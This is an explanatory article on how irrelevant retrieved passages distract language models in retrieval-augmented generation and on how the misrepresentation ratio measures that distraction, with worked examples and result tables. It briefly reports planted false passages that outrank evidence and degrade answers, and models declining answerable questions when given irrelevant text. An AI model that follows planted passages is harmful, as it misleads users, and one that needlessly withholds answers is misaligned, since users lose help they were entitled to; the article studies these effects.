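# How irrelevant retrieved passages distract large language models, and how the distraction is measured

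## What retrieval-augmented generation is and which passages count as irrelevant

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word or word fragment after another. Before the model answers, a search system looks through a collection of documents and copies the passages it finds into the prompt, the text that the model continues. Patrick Lewis and co-workers introduced the name in a 2020 paper. The method suits company documents and fast-changing subjects, which a model cannot have memorised in training.

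Some of the passages a search system finds do not contain the answer. Such a passage can lead the model to a wrong answer, even when another passage in the prompt contains the right one. An irrelevant passage is distracting if it makes a wrong answer more likely. Researchers have used "irrelevant", "related", "noise" and "distractor" in conflicting senses, so their results are hard to compare without knowing which passages each study put in the prompt.

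### From question to answer

In *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) use the question "In what city was Julius Erving born?" as their worked example. Erving is a retired American basketball player. The question comes from PopQA, a set of some 14,000 questions about people, places and works, which lists the answer as New York City.

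Before anyone asks a question, the operator cuts the collection into passages. In *The Power of Noise*, for instance, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) divided the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into about 21 million passages, most of them 100 words long. A neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The encoder in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) produces 1,024 numbers for each text.

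When the question arrives, the encoder turns it into an embedding as well, and the system computes a similarity score between the question q and every passage d. The usual score is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results:

s(q, d) = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₘdₘ

If the encoder scales every embedding to length 1, this equals the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings and lies between −1 and 1. This kind of search is called dense retrieval. The older sparse retrieval, which *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026) also describes, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question.

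The system sorts the passages by score and keeps the top k, often between three and twenty. Some systems then use a reranker, a second model that reorders this short list by estimated relevance. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) reranked the top 20 passages with a cross-encoder, which processes the question and a passage together instead of comparing two separately computed embeddings. Cross-encoders need far more computation, so they are practical only for a short list.

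The surviving passages go into the prompt. In the layout that Cuconasu and colleagues used, an instruction comes first: extract an answer of at most five tokens (words or word fragments) from the documents, or reply "NO-RES" if none of them contains it. The passages follow, and the question stands at the end. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) puts the last step into a formula,

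ŷ ~ p(Y | I, q, S),

in which the answer ŷ is a draw from a probability distribution that depends on the instruction I, the question q and the whole set S of retrieved passages. Nothing in the formula restricts the model to the useful members of S. A passage without the answer can shift the distribution too.

The model also has parametric memory, meaning whatever it can answer from training alone. Wu and colleagues first asked the model each question with no passages in the prompt, so that they could later see whether a passage had changed the answer.

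### Why a high score does not mean an answer

A similarity score measures how close two texts are in meaning, and a passage can be very close to a question without answering it. Cuconasu and colleagues give the example of someone who asks what colour Napoleon's horse was. A passage about the colour of his first wife Joséphine's horse would score high but would not help answer the question.

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested retrievers on pairs of documents in which only one document contained the answer. When the question was who publishes the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document repeated the game's title and added that the reviews were mixed. The other contained the sentence that names Ubisoft as publisher, but placed it between unrelated sentences about a town in Nigeria. Across 250 such pairs, each of the eight retrieval models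 in the main comparison scored the document with the answer higher in at most 8.0% of pairs. Contriever, the retriever that both Wu and Cuconasu used, did so in 0.4%. These pairs are a worst case, built to combine several known weaknesses of retrievers. In a simpler test, both documents opened with a sentence about the right subject, but only one of those sentences included the answer. The better retrievers scored the document with the answer higher on average, but the original Contriever did not.

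Better training can reduce such errors, but one limit is a matter of geometry. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider n passages whose embeddings have d numbers each. Suppose that for every possible set of k passages there is some question that scores this set above all the rest by a gap of at least 2γ. Then

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d,

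where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. The proof is short: two questions that call for different sets must have embeddings at least 2γ apart, and a space of d dimensions has room for only so many points at that distance. With a gap of 0.2 and a million passages, sets of two require at least 12 numbers per embedding, while sets of 1,000 require at least 3,296. Most web-scale search uses fewer than 1,000. For the Erving question, which needs a single passage, the bound hardly matters. It bites on broad questions with many correct passages, where some wanted combinations are out of reach for any embedding of practical size.

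Irrelevant passages also reach the prompt because a system set to return ten passages returns ten, even if the collection holds only one with the answer, or none. *ARMOR* (2026) classified the top three results for questions from three datasets, all of which require combining several facts, and found that a significant share of the results were irrelevant or merely on the same subject.

### The gold passage and the grades of irrelevant passage

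The gold passage, also called the evidence, contains the correct answer. A passage is irrelevant if it does not support an answer to the question, even if it is on the same topic. Wu and colleagues divide irrelevant passages into three grades by how close they are in meaning to the question. Their examples for Erving all point to the same wrong city, Baltimore.

An *unrelated* passage is about someone else. The paper's example describes C. J. Bonaparte's town house and country estate in and around Baltimore and does not mention Erving.

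A *partially related* passage joins two unrelated paragraphs. The first gives Erving's nickname, date of birth and number of children, but not his birthplace. The second is an encyclopedia description of Baltimore.

A *related* passage connects the man to the city. In the main example, Erving once played a memorable game in Baltimore that local fans still talk about. Another version compares his dedication with Bonaparte's. In a third, he receives a historical object linked to Bonaparte at a charity event in the city. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote these passages on request. The full procedure is described with the misrepresentation ratio, the measure built on it. Related passages are one kind of hard negative, the usual term for an irrelevant passage chosen or written because it closely resembles what the question asks for.

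None of these passages places Erving's birth in Baltimore, so a reader who relied only on them would still not know the birthplace.

Other researchers define these categories differently. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) counts "The capital of France is Paris" as related to the query "The capital of Germany is" because it states the same kind of fact about another country. By that rule, a statement of Bonaparte's birthplace would be related to the Erving question, but Wu classifies the Bonaparte passage as unrelated. *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues) calls a document "relevant" if it is on the topic, even when it lacks the answer. For a question about the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, a report on the 2021 prize counts as relevant. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses "unrelated"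 for documents that share the topic but carry no useful information. A finding that "related passages do more harm" is therefore hard to interpret without an example of the passages.

Researchers also need a way to check that a passage is irrelevant. The easiest is to search it for the exact text of the correct answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared this check with human labels on 115 deliberately difficult cases. The text search agreed with the labels in 80.9% of cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model that judged whether the passages held enough information to answer the question, agreed in 93.0%. Part of the difficulty is that some questions can be answered only by combining passages. For example, Bob's birthplace can be worked out from one passage that identifies Alice as his mother and another that gives New York as the birthplace of all her children.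 The passage about Bob's mother would look irrelevant on its own.

### Irrelevant passages and false ones

A passage that gives Baltimore as Erving's birthplace is false but not irrelevant, because it supports an answer. Wu and colleagues count any text that leads to a definite answer as relevant, whether or not the answer is correct. In their own example, the model's memory, written out as a passage, gives East Meadow, a suburb on Long Island, as his birthplace. This differs from the answer in PopQA, but the passage still counts as relevant. An irrelevant passage can also be false. The passage about the charity event with the Bonaparte heirloom is invented, and it is irrelevant because no birthplace can be inferred from it.

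Whether an outdated passage counts as irrelevant can depend on whether it includes its date. A dated report supports an answer only for that date. Without the date, the same sentence gives a wrong answer to the present question. Planted passages are deliberately false. Fayyaz and colleagues made some by replacing the correct answer with a plausible wrong one in a document designed to score high with retrievers. The retrievers ranked the planted document above the evidence every time, and GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, answered less accurately with it than with no document.

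Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the difference directly in *MisleadQA*. They wrote two misleading passages for each multiple-choice question, both pointing to the same wrong option. For a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, one passage correctly gives the wage for 2016, with the date, and the other falsely gives the 2016 figure as the wage for 2015. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 with 8 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and counted only questions that a model answered correctly with no passage.

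| Passages in the prompt | True, but about another date, place or entity | False |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| Misleading passage beside the gold passage | 0.9% | 21.0% |

Each percentage is the share of questions on which a model switched to the wrong option, averaged over the six models. OLMo-2-13B raises the first average because it switched on 72.8% of questions with the true passage alone, while the other five ranged from 16.4% to 26.1%. Each passage was a single claim that stated the date or place, which should make the mismatch easier to notice than in ordinary search results. Even so, the gap between the columns is large enough that a study that pools the two kinds of passage will overstate the harm from irrelevant ones.

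Several studies group irrelevant passages with factually wrong ones under a single name, such as "noise" or "distractors". *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024) lists off-topic documents and factual errors among seven types of "RAG noise", but reports on each type separately. *RbFT* (2025) groups irrelevant and counterfactual documents as "retrieval defects" and finds the counterfactual ones the most damaging. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write hard negatives, then removed those that helped to solve the problem. A passage that asserts a wrong answer would survive that filter. Some of the passages that Amiraz and colleagues generated mention a wrong answer only to deny it, and others present one as a mere possibility. Whether to count these passages as irrelevant or as factually wrong is debatable.

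### With the evidence and without it

Irrelevant passages reach a model in two situations. Either the prompt also contains the gold passage, and the model has to find it among the others, or retrieval has failed and every passage is irrelevant. Chen and colleagues tested the two separately. They measured accuracy when the evidence was present, and when it was absent they counted how often the model replied, as it was supposed to, that the documents were insufficient.

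Results with and without the gold passage should not be averaged together. As the table above shows, the same true but inapplicable passages changed 29.3% of answers without the gold passage and under 1% beside it. The desired behaviour also differs. When no passage holds the answer, a model might abstain or answer correctly from parametric memory, and which one the operator wants depends on the use. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the passages were insufficient. They attributed most of these correct answers to memory and some to lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. The same models abstained less when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it.

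In either situation, an answer can have one of four outcomes. A model asked about Erving after a passage on his memorable game may correctly answer New York City. It may answer Baltimore, which counts as distracted because that city comes from the passage. It may also abstain, meaning it declines to answer, or make another error, such as answering Philadelphia. Wang and colleagues report all four outcomes for six models. Given only the true but inapplicable passage, the models answered correctly on 56.8% of questions, gave the distracted answer on 29.3%, abstained on 12.2% and chose another wrong option on 1.7%. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between the last three outcomes, and a model that never answered would get a perfect score on distraction rate alone.

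The "other error" category matters because models also make mistakes when nothing distracts them. Cuconasu and colleagues give an example where the only passage in the prompt explains that Han Solo won the spaceship Millennium Falcon from Lando Calrissian. When asked who owned it before Han Solo, the model answered "Han Solo". If the prompt had also contained irrelevant passages, the error might have been blamed on them. For the tests with evidence present, Wang and colleagues therefore kept only questions that a model answered correctly both with no passage and with the gold passage alone.

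## How the misrepresentation ratio is built and computed

The misrepresentation ratio (MR) is the share of questions on which a model switches from the answer it gave from memory to one that an irrelevant passage suggests. Wu and colleagues defined it together with the uncertainty ratio (UR), the share of questions on which the model replies that it is not sure. In an illustration from an earlier version of their paper, the model is given the passage about Bonaparte's town house, notes that the text does not give Erving's birthplace, and answers New York from memory. Given the passage about Erving's memorable game instead, it answers Baltimore and cites his lasting connection with the city.

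Counting such changes requires a record of the model's answer before it saw any passage, and a passage that points to one particular wrong answer without supporting it. The main tests used four models, all from 2023 or earlier: OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Google's Gemini Pro, and Meta's Llama2-7B, a small open model.

### From database facts to a memory answer

The questions come from two datasets, PopQA and EntityQuestions. Each question starts as a triple, a database fact with a subject, a relationship and an object. The triple for Erving is (Julius Erving, place of birth, New York City), and a template turns it into the question about his birthplace. PopQA covers 16 relationships, including occupation, director and capital. Wu and colleagues dropped the EntityQuestions relationships that PopQA already covered and drew 1,500 questions at random for each of the remaining 17.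 Removing questions with many possible answers left 14,267 from PopQA and 24,031 from EntityQuestions. The triples make it easy to find plausible wrong answers, because one person's birthplace can serve as a wrong answer to the question about another's.

Each model then answered the questions with no passages in the prompt. For this step Wu and colleagues followed Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* studied how models react to passages that contradict their memory. In that procedure the model gives an answer together with a short background text that backs it up. If the model replies "unknown", the question drops out. Two checks follow:

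- A second model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, tests whether the background text supports the answer. Xie and colleagues inspected 200 of its verdicts by hand and found 99% of them correct.
- The model answers the question again with its own background text as the only passage. If the answer changes, the question drops out, because the model evidently had no firm answer. On PopQA this happened with 4.7% of questions for Llama2-7B and 16.6% for Vicuna-33B, another open model of 2023.

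Neither check removes wrong answers. Xie and colleagues kept them on purpose because incorrect information is also part of what a model has stored. Without passages, GPT-4 answered 48.7% of the PopQA questions wrongly, and Llama2-7B 75.9%. The "memory answer" in Wu's experiments is therefore whatever the model answered consistently, right or wrong.

Each model has its own question set because each passes the checks on different questions. Wu and colleagues constructed irrelevant passages for 11,234 PopQA questions. Of these, 8,457 remained for GPT-4 Turbo, 6,487 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 6,246 for Llama2-7B and 4,687 for Gemini Pro. The MRs of two models are therefore computed on partly different questions, and the choice of questions can reverse a comparison. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023) compared several sizes of InstructGPT, an earlier family of OpenAI models,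 on passages that contradicted their memory. The larger models kept their memorised answers less often on the questions that each model could answer from memory, but more often on the full set, because they had memorised more answers.

### Constructing the three grades of passage

Contriever retrieved the ten highest-scoring Wikipedia passages for each question. Wu and colleagues used the results for individual questions and also pooled them by relationship, so that when they built a passage for Erving, for example, they could use all the passages found for birthplace questions.

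To get an *unrelated* passage, they took the passages from the same relationship that named another subject and that subject's own object, and chose the one that scored highest against the Erving question. This was the text on Bonaparte and Baltimore.

The first paragraph of the *partially related* passage comes from the Erving question's own top ten and must mention Erving but not New York City. For the second paragraph, Wu and colleagues searched the pool for the highest-scoring passage that contained the answer to its own question. They took that answer, Baltimore, as the wrong object and fetched the introduction of its Wikipedia article. They often found no suitable Wikipedia passage for this grade, which is the main reason the PopQA set shrank from 14,267 to 11,234 questions.

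GPT-4 Turbo wrote the *related* passages. A single prompt asked it for three paragraphs that would distract from the real answer and connect Erving strongly with Baltimore. Each paragraph makes the connection differently:

- A *misleading linkage* ties the subject directly to the wrong object, as in the story of the memorable game.
- *Common characteristics* compares the subject with someone for whom the wrong object is the true answer. For Erving this is Bonaparte, whose birth in Baltimore the text mentions.
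- A *fictional anecdote* invents an episode involving both people, such as the charity event with the Bonaparte heirloom, and again mentions Bonaparte's birthplace.

Wu and colleagues forbade GPT-4 Turbo to claim or hint that Erving was, or was not, born in Baltimore. If it found a paragraph too hard to write under these conditions, it was to return "null". This ban separates the related passages from false ones, but Wu and colleagues describe no check of whether GPT-4 Turbo obeyed it. At least one of the printed passages comes close to breaking it. The question is who founded Åkerö Castle in Sweden, and the wrong answer is Carl Gustaf Wrangel, a seventeenth-century field marshal. The passage credits Wrangel with "extensive involvement in the development of numerous estates and castles" and compares his influence to the influences visible in Åkerö's design. It never names him as the founder,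 but a reader could fairly take it as a hint that he was. If other passages resemble this one, MR to that extent measures the response to weak evidence as well as to irrelevant text.

Wu and colleagues measured how similar the constructed passages are to the questions by scoring each passage with Contriever. The scores rose from unrelated to partially related to related passages, and the related passages scored about as high as the top Wikipedia result for the same question. A related passage would therefore have a real chance of reaching the prompt if it were in the collection. Many earlier experiments had used random or low-ranked passages, which a good search system would rarely return.

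A similarity score cannot establish whether real collections contain many such passages. The check also relies on one retriever, Contriever, and Fayyaz and colleagues found that its scores depend little on whether a document contains the answer.

No variant of related passage dominated. On EntityQuestions, the three variants scored highest in 40%, 31% and 29% of cases. For tests with one passage, Wu and colleagues used the highest-scoring variant for each question, so their figures for related passages reflect the closest of the three.

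GPT-4 Turbo, one of the four models, was also tested on passages it had written itself. In a pilot of 1,000 cases by Xie and colleagues, models were as receptive to false passages from ChatGPT as to those from GPT-4, which is some evidence that the choice of writer matters little. But those passages asserted a wrong answer, and such passages are easier to write than ones that only suggest it.

### The multiple-choice test and the two formulas

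In the main test the prompt contains one irrelevant passage, the question and three options in random order. The instruction is to choose the best option according to "the given information and your knowledge", so the model may use its memory. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Erving question, the options were:

- Julius Erving was born in East Meadow, New York (the memory answer).
- Julius Erving was born in Baltimore (the irrelevant answer, which a template generates from the wrong object).
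- I'm not sure.

Wu and colleagues took this format from Xie and colleagues, who had adopted it because a free-text reply can mention both answers and leave the model's choice unclear. The format also leaves out the correct answer, here New York City, whenever the memory answer is wrong. The model can then only repeat its mistake, adopt the passage's suggestion or choose the option for being unsure.

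Wu and colleagues define both ratios in words, without a formula, and do not state the denominator. The simplest reading is that both ratios divide by N, the number of questions kept for the model:

N = n(memory) + n(irrelevant) + n(not sure)

MR = 100 × n(irrelevant) / N

UR = 100 × n(not sure) / N

Here n(memory) is the number of questions on which the model picks its memory answer, and likewise for the other two options. A small sample in the paper's appendix supports reading UR as a share of all questions. Out of 100 EntityQuestions cases, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose "I'm not sure" 73 times with an unrelated passage, 39 times with a partially related one and 22 times with a related one. These counts are close to the published URs for the full set, which are 66.1%, 37.7% and 26.7%. It is still an assumption that MR has the same denominator, but the paper lists the two percentages side by side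 and doesn't indicate that their denominators differ.

The choice of denominator is not a formality, because an older measure with a similar name divides by something else. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, edited passages so that they supported a new answer. In one, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. They then counted how often a model gave the original answer, pₒ, and how often the substitute, pₛ. Their memorization ratio is

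M_R = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ).

Some later work, such as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), also abbreviates the memorization ratio as MR. This invites confusion, because a high memorization ratio means that the model kept its original answer, while a high misrepresentation ratio means that it switched. Longpre and colleagues also counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the unedited passage, and they excluded answers that matched neither the original nor the substituted one from the denominator. Xie and colleagues used the same formula, which excludes "uncertain" replies. Wu's ratio, as read here, keeps those replies in the denominator.

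### A worked example

Suppose, with invented counts, that 200 questions pass the checks for a model, and that its memory answer is right on 110 of them and wrong on 90. The model then sees one related passage per question and chooses among the three options.

| Option chosen after the passage | Memory answer was right | Memory answer was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory answer | 72 | 48 | 120 |
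| Irrelevant answer | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| "I'm not sure" | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

MR is 30/200, or 15%, and UR is 50/200, or 25%.

Neither figure is an error rate. With the passage, the model gives a definite wrong answer to 78 questions, or 39%: the 30 switches plus 48 earlier mistakes that it repeats. Only 18 of the switches replace a right answer with a wrong one; the other 12 replace one wrong answer with another. The number of correct answers falls from 110 to 72, a drop of 19 percentage points. More than half of that drop comes from 20 questions that MR does not count, because the model answered them correctly without the passage but responded that it was not sure when given the passage.

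This matters most for models with poor memory. Llama2-7B had the highest MRs in Wu's experiments, above 70% on PopQA even with unrelated passages. Since about three quarters of its initial PopQA answers in Xie's test were wrong, many of its switches were probably from one wrong answer to another. The ratio still shows how easily a passage changes the model's answer, but accuracy must fall by less than the ratio suggests.

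### When the gold passage is in the prompt

In some tests, Wu and colleagues add relevant passages to the irrelevant ones. They don't count an answer in these tests as misrepresentation if it follows the model's memory or the gold passage, because they class both sources as relevant.

MR can count a wrong answer as a success, as the Åkerö question shows. GPT-3.5 Turbo's memory answer was Axel Oxenstierna, a Swedish chancellor. The gold passage in the prompt explained that the correct answer is Carl Gustaf Tessin, who bought the estate in 1748 and commissioned the present building. The four options included both names, and five irrelevant passages pointed to Wrangel. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose Oxenstierna, which MR counts as a success because the model did not choose Wrangel. A model that always repeated its memory answer, whatever the gold passage said, would have an MR of zero.

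### Switches that the passage may not have caused

A model may pick the irrelevant option for reasons other than the passage. Its answers vary from one run to the next, and the options themselves show it the word "Baltimore". In another of the paper's examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo was asked to name the screenwriter of *The Man*. Given the same passages, it chose Gore Vidal when the options listed him, but named Jim Piddock, its memory answer, when it had to reply in its own words. The consistency check removes the questions on which a model is least stable, but Wu and colleagues report no run with the same three options and no passage, which would show how many switches happen without the passage.

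Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) built such a control into their tests of newer models in *The Illusion of Robustness*. For each benchmark question, they sampled 20 answers with about 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words placed before the question and 20 without. Two batches of 20 answers would differ a little by chance even if the added text had no effect. To estimate this chance difference, they repeatedly drew both batches from the answers given without the text and averaged the differences between them. They then subtracted this average from the observed change.

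After this correction, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on individual questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, still changed by 4.6 percentage points on average. Its overall accuracy fell by only 2.1 points, because gains on some questions offset part of the losses on others. MR can't count such gains, because in the test with one irrelevant passage, a model whose answer from memory is wrong can't switch to the correct answer, which isn't on the list.

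### Setting aside the "not sure" answers

A model can also lower its MR by answering "I'm not sure" more often. Suppose the invented model above gave that answer on 100 questions instead of 50, and picked the irrelevant answer on 20 instead of 30. Its MR would fall from 15% to 10%, but it would still pick the irrelevant answer on 20% of the questions where it made a choice (20 out of 100, compared with 30 out of 150 before).

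The published figures allow the same calculation. If the three options exhaust the answers, the share of definite answers that went to the irrelevant option is

MR / (100 − UR).

Wu and colleagues do not make this adjustment. The last column below shows the result of applying it to their PopQA figures for the two models that most often answered "not sure".

| Model | Passage | MR | UR | Irrelevant share of definite answers |
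|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Unrelated | 5.5% | 72.3% | 19.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Partially related | 10.0% | 59.2% | 24.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Related | 22.5% | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| Gemini Pro | Unrelated | 5.3% | 74.2% | 20.5% |
| Gemini Pro | Partially related | 5.9% | 58.8% | 14.3% |
| Gemini Pro | Related | 10.3% | 45.3% | 18.8% |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, MR quadruples from unrelated to related passages, while the adjusted share rises by a little more than half. For Gemini Pro, MR nearly doubles, but the adjusted share falls slightly. GPT-4 Turbo seldom said it was not sure, and its adjusted shares of 9%, 10% and 17% follow the same pattern as its MR. So do those of Llama2-7B, at 76%, 86% and 84%. On EntityQuestions, the adjusted shares for Gemini Pro are 17%, 8% and 18%, again with no steady rise. Much of the apparent effect of relatedness for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini Pro therefore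 comes from the models answering more often when the passage is on the subject.

The adjusted share can also mislead, because it is computed on different sets of questions for different grades of passage. Gemini Pro gave a definite answer to about a quarter of the PopQA questions with unrelated passages and to more than half with related ones, and these two groups of questions may differ in difficulty. If unrelated passages made the model say "not sure" mainly where it would otherwise have kept its memory answer, the remaining definite answers would contain an unusually high proportion of switches. The published percentages are not enough to rule this out. A fairer comparison would use only the questions on which the model gave a definite answer under all three grades, which requires the answers to each question.

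It is also unclear whether a "not sure" answer is a good or bad result. In the appendix sample, 57 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 73 "not sure" replies to unrelated passages explained that the information gave no details about the question, so the model had detected that the passage was irrelevant. But it had answered the same question consistently before, and the instruction allowed it to use its own knowledge, so the passage still kept the user from getting an answer. Amiraz and colleagues remove this ambiguity from their measure, the distracting effect, by telling the model to abstain whenever the passage lacks the answer.

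## What the misrepresentation-ratio experiments found

In 2024, Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Llama2-7B. All four switched to the suggested wrong answer more often after a related passage than after an unrelated one. Including one supporting passage in the prompt removed most of the effect, and adding further irrelevant passages brought part of it back. These models all date from 2023 or earlier and current models far surpass them, so the percentages are not estimates for present-day systems.

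### Closeness to the question

In the main test, the prompt contained one irrelevant passage and no evidence. The table gives MR for the three grades of passage, then UR for the same grades.

| Model | Dataset | MR, unrelated | MR, partially related | MR, related | UR, unrelated | UR, partially related | UR, related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | PopQA | 8.2% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 9.0% | 15.3% | 9.2% |
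| GPT-3.5 Turbo | PopQA | 5.5% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 72.3% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gemini Pro | PopQA | 5.3% | 5.9% | 10.3% | 74.2% | 58.8% | 45.3% |
| Llama2-7B | PopQA | 72.2% | 85.1% | 83.5% | 5.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | EntityQuestions | 4.9% | 4.3% | 10.2% | 15.8% | 12.7% | 10.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | EntityQuestions | 3.6% | 5.0% | 11.9% | 66.1% | 37.7% | 26.7% |
| Gemini Pro | EntityQuestions | 3.3% | 4.1% | 9.5% | 80.7% | 51.0% | 47.8% |
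| Llama2-7B | EntityQuestions | 57.3% | 62.3% | 68.4% | 6.0% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

On PopQA, MR was nearly twice as high with related passages as with unrelated ones for GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro, and four times as high for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama2-7B switched answers on most questions even after an unrelated passage, and related passages raised its MR by another 11 points on each dataset. The larger Llama2-13B had an MR of 61% with related passages, in a sample of only 100 questions. MR was lower on EntityQuestions than on PopQA for every model and grade of passage. The two datasets cover different relationships, and the reason for the gap is unclear.

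MR did not rise steadily with relatedness, because partially related passages gave Llama2-7B its highest MR on PopQA and GPT-4 Turbo its lowest on EntityQuestions. Both departures are small. By a rough calculation from the question counts, which treats the answers under different grades as independent, the Llama2-7B difference is about 2.5 standard errors and the GPT-4 Turbo difference is about 2. On PopQA, GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 8.2% to 8.5% is no larger than chance would produce. For the three stronger models, most of the increase therefore came with the related passages. Llama2-7B may have departed from the pattern because it tended to pick whichever option named something in the passage. The partially related passage for Erving, for example, ends with an encyclopedia entry on Baltimore, which would encourage that tendency.

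If every response was one of the three options, subtracting MR and UR from 100 gives the percentage of questions on which a model kept its memory answer. GPT-4 Turbo kept 82.8% of its PopQA answers after an unrelated passage and 75.8% after a related one. The share rose for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 22.2% to 49.2%, and for Gemini Pro, from 20.5% to 44.4%, because both models replied "I'm not sure" far less often after related passages.

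For GPT-3.5 Turbo, moving from unrelated to related passages added 17 switches and removed 44 "not sure" replies per 100 questions. The related passages are therefore worse overall only if a switch is more than about 2.6 times as harmful as a non-answer. That condition is easily met in a medical or legal service, but might not be in a trivia app.

GPT-3.5 Turbo lost answers to "not sure" on multiple-choice tests, and another model showed a similar loss on a different kind of test. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don’t Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues classified a model's replies as answers or refusals. Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model of 2024, refused 2.7% of questions with no passages and 36.3% with ten irrelevant ones, which a search system and a reranker had selected for difficulty. It refused 35.5% of the questions it could usually answer from memory. Of the answers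 it still gave, 16.8% were correct, down from 41.1% without passages.

In Wu's test, the question, options and instruction stay the same and only the passage changes, which suggests that the passages cause the differences in MR between grades. The test had no control run without a passage, so the absolute level of MR is uncertain, but this affects all three grades alike.

The passages differ in how they were produced as well as in closeness. The unrelated and partially related passages come from Wikipedia, whereas GPT-4 Turbo wrote the related ones under instructions to distract from the answer. A passage written to mislead may do more harm than an equally close one that wasn't. The jump in MR at the last grade could reflect either closeness or design, and the experiment does not separate them.

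### More passages, and evidence beside them

The next experiment varied the number of irrelevant and supporting passages. To limit the cost, Wu and colleagues ran it only on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama2-7B. The prompt contains one related passage in the 1:0 setting, as before, and all three variants of related passage in the 3:0 setting. The 1:1 and 3:1 settings add one supporting passage, the background text that the model wrote when it first answered the question.

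| Irrelevant : supporting | GPT-3.5 Turbo, PopQA | Llama2-7B, PopQA | GPT-3.5 Turbo, EntityQuestions | Llama2-7B, EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 22.5% | 83.5% | 11.9% | 68.4% |
| 3:0 | 27.4% | 91.1% | 11.8% | 77.9% |
| 1:1 | 1.7% | 11.8% | 0.9% | 7.2% |
| 3:1 | 5.5% | 42.4% | 1.6% | 28.4% |

Supporting text had by far the largest effect. Adding it to a single irrelevant passage cut MR by 86% to 92%, depending on the model and dataset. Adding two more irrelevant passages raised MR again, and on PopQA it reached more than three times its level with one passage of each kind for both models. Llama2-7B went from following the irrelevant passage on about one question in eight to following the irrelevant passages on more than two in five.

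When the prompt held no supporting text, extra irrelevant passages mattered less. MR rose by 5 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo on PopQA and by 8 to 10 points for Llama2-7B, whose MR had little room left to rise. It did not rise for GPT-3.5 Turbo on EntityQuestions, an exception to the clear upward trend with quantity that Wu and colleagues describe.

The supporting text in these tests was unusually persuasive because models tend to rely on text that agrees with what they hold in memory. Wu and colleagues chose the memory text partly for that reason. The consistency check strengthened the effect, so MR would be close to zero by construction with that text and no irrelevant passage.

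The text can also be false. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly credited Åkerö Castle to Axel Oxenstierna. A low MR in the 1:1 setting is therefore desirable only where the model's first answer was right.

Evidence from outside the model can also work. When Zhou, Huang and colleagues replaced one of the ten irrelevant passages with a passage that contained the answer, Qwen-2.5-7B stopped refusing and answered 86.3% of the questions correctly. Because this evidence came from the dataset rather than the model's memory, the result is a better guide to what a gold passage does in practice. However, it only covers short factual questions that a single passage can answer.

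In the same experiments, Zhou, Huang and colleagues report that larger numbers of supporting and irrelevant passages did not significantly change the answers of Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, another open model from 2024, which casts doubt on how general the effect of quantity is. The results probably differ from Wu's because Wu's three related passages all suggest the same wrong answer, while ten search results usually mention many different people and places. Going from 1:1 to 3:1 changes the number of irrelevant passages, their share of the prompt and the number that agree with one another. A 3:3 setting would help separate the effect of number from the effect of share, and using three passages that suggest three different cities would show how much agreement matters.

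Wu and colleagues also tried a prompt with more passages, five irrelevant and two relevant. With this prompt, changing the instructions did little to protect GPT-3.5 Turbo from distraction and sometimes made its results worse.

### Multiple choice, true or false, and free answers

The figures given so far from Wu's experiments all come from multiple-choice questions, but Wu and colleagues also repeated the 3:1 test in two other formats. In the true-or-false format, the model judges the statement "Julius Erving was born in Baltimore", and the reply "true" counts as distracted. In the free-form format, the model sees only the passages and the question, and it answers in its own words.

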